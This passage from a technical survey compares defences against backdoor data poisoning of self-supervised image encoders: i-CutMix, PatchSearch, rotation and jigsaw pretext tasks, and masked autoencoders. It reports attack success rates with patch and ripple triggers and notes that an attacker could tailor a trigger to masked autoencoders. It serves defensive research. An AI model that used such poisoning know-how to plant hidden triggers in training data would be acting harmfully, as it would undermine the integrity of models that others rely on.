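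The mixed view then contains the whole trigger, but the ambulance makes up three quarters of its target. An encoder that responds only to the trigger might assign a probability of 0.99 to the Rottweiler picture and 0.001 to the ambulance. Its loss would be about 5.2, more than nine times the minimum.

Saha and colleagues tested a trigger with no fixed class. They pasted the square on 5% of ImageNet-100's images, about 6,500, chosen at random from all classes. Accuracy on triggered images was 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for a clean encoder. They believe the drop was small because the encoder did not associate the square strongly with any one class.

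### Tests on ImageNet-100

In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) tested i-CutMix against the coloured square, alone and with their PatchSearch filter. They used ten pairs of target class and trigger, and trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels. ViT-B is a vision transformer, much larger than ResNet-18. Each cell gives ACC, accuracy on triggered images and ASR, in that order, in per cent.

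| Encoder | Poison ratio | Unpoisoned data | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 70.5 / 64.6 / 0.5 | 70.6 / 46.9 / 34.5 | 75.6 / 72.2 / 4.9 | 70.2 / 64.5 / 0.8 | 75.2 / 74.2 / 0.4 |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 1.0% | 70.5 / 64.7 / 0.5 | 70.7 / 37.7 / 51.2 | 75.5 / 70.2 / 8.8 | 70.1 / 63.7 / 1.5 | 75.0 / 74.0 / 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 49.7 / 46.5 / 0.7 | 50.0 / 40.9 / 14.2 | 55.4 / 53.0 / 2.5 | 49.7 / 46.3 / 0.8 | 55.3 / 53.8 / 0.6 |
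| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 65.7 / 60.6 / 0.5 | 66.5 / 35.3 / 42.0 | 67.0 / 61.0 / 7.4 | 66.4 / 61.5 / 0.7 | 66.8 / 64.5 / 0.5 |

i-CutMix reduced the ASR by 82% to 86% in all four settings, which is a remarkably steady result for two network types and three training methods. Some of the backdoor survived. The classifiers still assigned about 5 to 30 times as many triggered images to the target class as classifiers on unpoisoned encoders trained with i-CutMix.

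i-CutMix raised accuracy by about five points with both versions of MoCo but by only half a point with BYOL. As with blur, the gain does not come from removing the backdoor, since the pattern was similar on unpoisoned data, where MoCo v3's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 75.6% and BYOL's was almost unchanged, at 65.7% and 65.8%.

Accuracy on triggered images measures whether the classifier still recognises what is in the picture. A patch lowers accuracy even without a backdoor, because it covers part of the scene. For the unpoisoned MoCo v3 encoder, the patch lowered accuracy by about six percentage points without i-CutMix and by only 1.2 points with it. At the lower poison ratio, the poisoned encoder trained with i-CutMix classified 72.2% of triggered images correctly, compared with 64.6% for an unpoisoned encoder trained without i-CutMix.

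i-CutMix needs no trusted images and no second training run. It also gives no list of suspects, so a defender who relies on it never learns that someone has poisoned the data.

Combining i-CutMix with the PatchSearch filter gave the best results, but the order matters. Tejankar and colleagues first trained PatchSearch's encoder without i-CutMix, because i-CutMix weakens the backdoor and makes it harder to find. They then used i-CutMix in a second training run on the filtered images. Even without i-CutMix, the attack on MoCo v2 was too weak for the filter to detect, so they filtered that dataset with the MoCo v3 encoder.

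At a poison ratio of 1%, PatchSearch has the same problem as ASSET and DIFT, since a successful filter removes nearly the whole target class. The classifier's errors on untriggered images are one of the few signs of the effect. With PatchSearch and i-CutMix combined, it wrongly assigned an average of 39 such images to the target class, compared with about 16 for an unpoisoned encoder trained with i-CutMix. Adding the trigger raised the average only to 41, so the backdoor was almost gone. The extra errors probably arose because the encoder had learned the target class less well, which i-CutMix did not fix.

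### Which part of i-CutMix does the work

Tejankar and colleagues also tested three variants of i-CutMix, using MoCo v3 with Rottweilers as the target class and a poison ratio of 0.5%. One variant pasted a rectangle from another image but kept the whole training target on the image underneath. The other two pasted a black box or random noise instead. Counts in the last column are out of 4,950 triggered images.

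| Change to the views | ACC | Accuracy on triggered images | Triggered images assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 42.9% | 1,412 |
| i-CutMix | 75.6% | 70.5% | 268 |
| Pasting, undivided target | 71.4% | 68.7% | 104 |
| Black box | 71.5% | 42.3% | 1,333 |
| Random noise | 70.5% | 46.7% | 1,480 |

Covering part of the picture with a black box had no effect on the backdoor, although the box hides the trigger as well as a piece of another photograph would. The defence therefore depends on what the pasted piece contains. An encoder can easily learn to ignore a black box, but a piece of a real photograph contains the kinds of features it normally relies on, so it has to weigh that piece against the rest of the picture to match the mixed view correctly.

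The undivided target gave better protection than i-CutMix itself, which makes sense for a trigger that ends up in the wrong picture. Under i-CutMix, the poisoned Rottweiler picture still counts for a quarter of the target when it supplies a quarter of the view. With an undivided target it counts for nothing, so the encoder has to disregard the trigger completely. But the divided target accounts for most of the accuracy gain, so a defender has to choose between about four points of accuracy and a smaller remaining backdoor. This comparison covers only one target class, and the trade-off might differ for others.

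Tejankar and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that pasting makes the encoder use the whole image instead of small patches. They tested this on encoders trained without poisoned images. For each training image, they pasted its most influential patch on other images and counted how many of them moved to the source image's cluster. The highest count for the class "chime" fell from 690 to 46 when they trained BYOL with i-CutMix. The sum of the highest counts from every class fell by 71.3% for BYOL and 45.4% for MoCo v3.

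Those encoders had never seen the trigger, so i-CutMix must reduce the effect of small patches in general. Pasting the trigger into other images may also add to the protection. The paper does not include an experiment that pastes pieces only from clean images, which would separate the two effects.

These tests do not cover CTRL's ripple, which is a harder case because it fills the whole poisoned image. If that image supplies a quarter of a mixed view, the ripple covers a quarter of the view, and the poisoned image gets a quarter of the target. The two shares always match, so the encoder is not penalised for treating the ripple as a sign of the target class. A small patch, by contrast, can fit entirely within the pasted quarter. By this reasoning, i-CutMix should work less well against CTRL than against a small patch, and pasting with an undivided target might work better.

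### Jigsaw puzzles and rotations

Saha and colleagues tried older tasks without paired views, which should prevent the backdoor if pulling two views together creates it. In Jigsaw, the encoder sees shuffled tiles of a picture and has to identify which of 2,000 fixed orders they are in. In RotNet, it has to identify whether a picture is rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

They compared these with MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls a view towards its partner's nearest neighbours. The set-up was otherwise the same as in their patch attack on half a class. The counts are again averages out of 4,950, with the count for a clean encoder in brackets.

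| Pretraining task | ACC, 1% of labels | Triggered images assigned to target class | ACC, 10% of labels | Triggered images assigned to target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 461 (23) | 61.6% | 606 (19) |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 1,442 (15) | 72.7% | 1,872 (17) |
| MSF | 60.1% | 830 (13) | 68.4% | 1,491 (14) |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 58 (47) | 35.1% | 46 (48) |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 63 (49) | 40.6% | 32 (35) |

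The attack had almost no targeted effect on Jigsaw or RotNet. It also failed in an earlier draft of the paper, in which Saha and colleagues poisoned the entire target class and trained the classifier on all the labels. Over five target classes, the average count was 29 for Jigsaw and 35 for RotNet, compared with 2,383 for MoCo v2 and 3,292 for BYOL. (These averages come from the five individual results. For every method except MoCo v2, the draft's own averages match only three of the five.)

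More labels narrow the accuracy gap but do not close it. With all the labels, Jigsaw and RotNet reached 45% and 48%, while MoCo v2 reached 68% and BYOL 77%. A loss of 20 or 30 points is larger than that of almost any other defence whose effect on accuracy has been measured.

The low counts also don't capture all the damage. With 10% of the labels, the poisoned RotNet encoders classified 26.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 34.6% for the clean encoder. In the draft, when "vacuum cleaner" was the target class, accuracy on triggered images fell from 41.1% to 13.1%, yet the classifier labelled only 18 of them as vacuum cleaners. RotNet had evidently learned to respond to the square without associating it with the target class.

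The rotation task may explain this. The square is a pattern of colours with a definite top and bottom, and it turns with the picture. An encoder that recognises the square can use it to work out the rotation and rely less on the vacuum cleaner. The square then indicates whether a picture is upright or upside down, whatever the picture shows. Recognising the square helps less with Jigsaw, whose accuracy on triggered images hardly changed.

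### Filling in hidden parts of an image

Masked autoencoders (MAE) are a newer alternative with much better accuracy. Training divides the picture into small squares and hides most of them, 75% in Saha and colleagues' set-up. The encoder processes only the visible squares, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden squares, $x_p$ the true pixels of square $p$ and $\hat{x}_p$ the reconstruction, the loss is essentially

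$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M}\lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p\rVert^2$$

An encoder trained to match two views of an image can do so largely by recognising a trigger that appears in both. A masked autoencoder has to reconstruct the hidden parts of the image, and recognising the trigger helps little with most of them. The decoder still needs information about fur, grass and sky, so the encoder has to represent the scene even when a trigger is present.

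The encoder can still learn some link between trigger and class. If the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, its presence suggests that the hidden squares probably show black fur. The visible part of a ripple trigger also helps predict the ripple in the hidden squares, so training encourages the encoder to represent it.

Pan and colleagues included a masked autoencoder in the CIFAR-10 tests of their ASSET filter. Before filtering, CTRL had an ASR of 15.9% on the masked autoencoder, compared with 39.7% to 61.4% on BYOL, MoCo V3 and SimCLR. This was still ten times the 1.58% of a clean masked autoencoder, so the change of task weakened the backdoor but did not prevent it. ASSET's filtering reduced the ASR to 3.42%.

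The patch attacks had even less effect. The classifier assigned 83 triggered images to the target class for the checkerboard and 104 for the coloured square, compared with 70 for a clean encoder. The counts were between 374 and 455 with the three methods that pair views.

The masked autoencoder also had the highest accuracy in these tests. It reached 89.2% without poison, two to four points more than the other three methods. With CTRL's poison and no filter, it reached 87.2%, slightly ahead of them.

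Saha and colleagues had already found that their backdoor attack had a weak effect on masked autoencoders trained on ImageNet-100. Their patch raised the number of triggered images assigned to the target class from 13 to 82 on average, though the number reached 291 for "gas mask". They warned that their evaluation might partly explain the weak effect. Masked autoencoders did poorly with a linear classifier and few labels, so they had fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean labelled images, which can erase some of a backdoor.

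Tejankar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a poisoned MoCo v3 encoder on 1% of the labels reduced its count from 1,709 to 686. A poisoned masked autoencoder with the same network, fine-tuned on the same share of labels, had a count of 98. Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain only part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the masked autoencoder's average covers four target classes instead of ten, and Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned it for 90 epochs and MoCo v3 for 30. Pan and colleagues' tests avoid the effect of fine-tuning the encoder, because they trained only the last layer on the labelled images.

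The accuracy advantage on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to ImageNet-100 when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, Tejankar and colleagues measured 65.7% accuracy for the poisoned masked autoencoder and 78.2% for a MoCo v3 encoder protected by PatchSearch and i-CutMix, which also had a lower count, 17. With 10% of the labels, the autoencoder reached 84.0% with a count of 40, and the MoCo v3 encoder reached 84.9% with a count of 11.

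The same pattern appeared in publicly released encoders pretrained on the full ImageNet without any attack. The masked autoencoder was 13 points behind MoCo v3 with 1% of the labels, about one point behind with 10%, and half a point ahead with all the labels. The masked autoencoder therefore suits a defender who has many labelled images and can fine-tune the encoder separately for each task.

These tests may also understate the risk to masked autoencoders, because their attacks seem to depend on training that matches two views. An attacker who expected a masked autoencoder could design a trigger that helps to predict hidden squares, but none of these experiments includes such a trigger.
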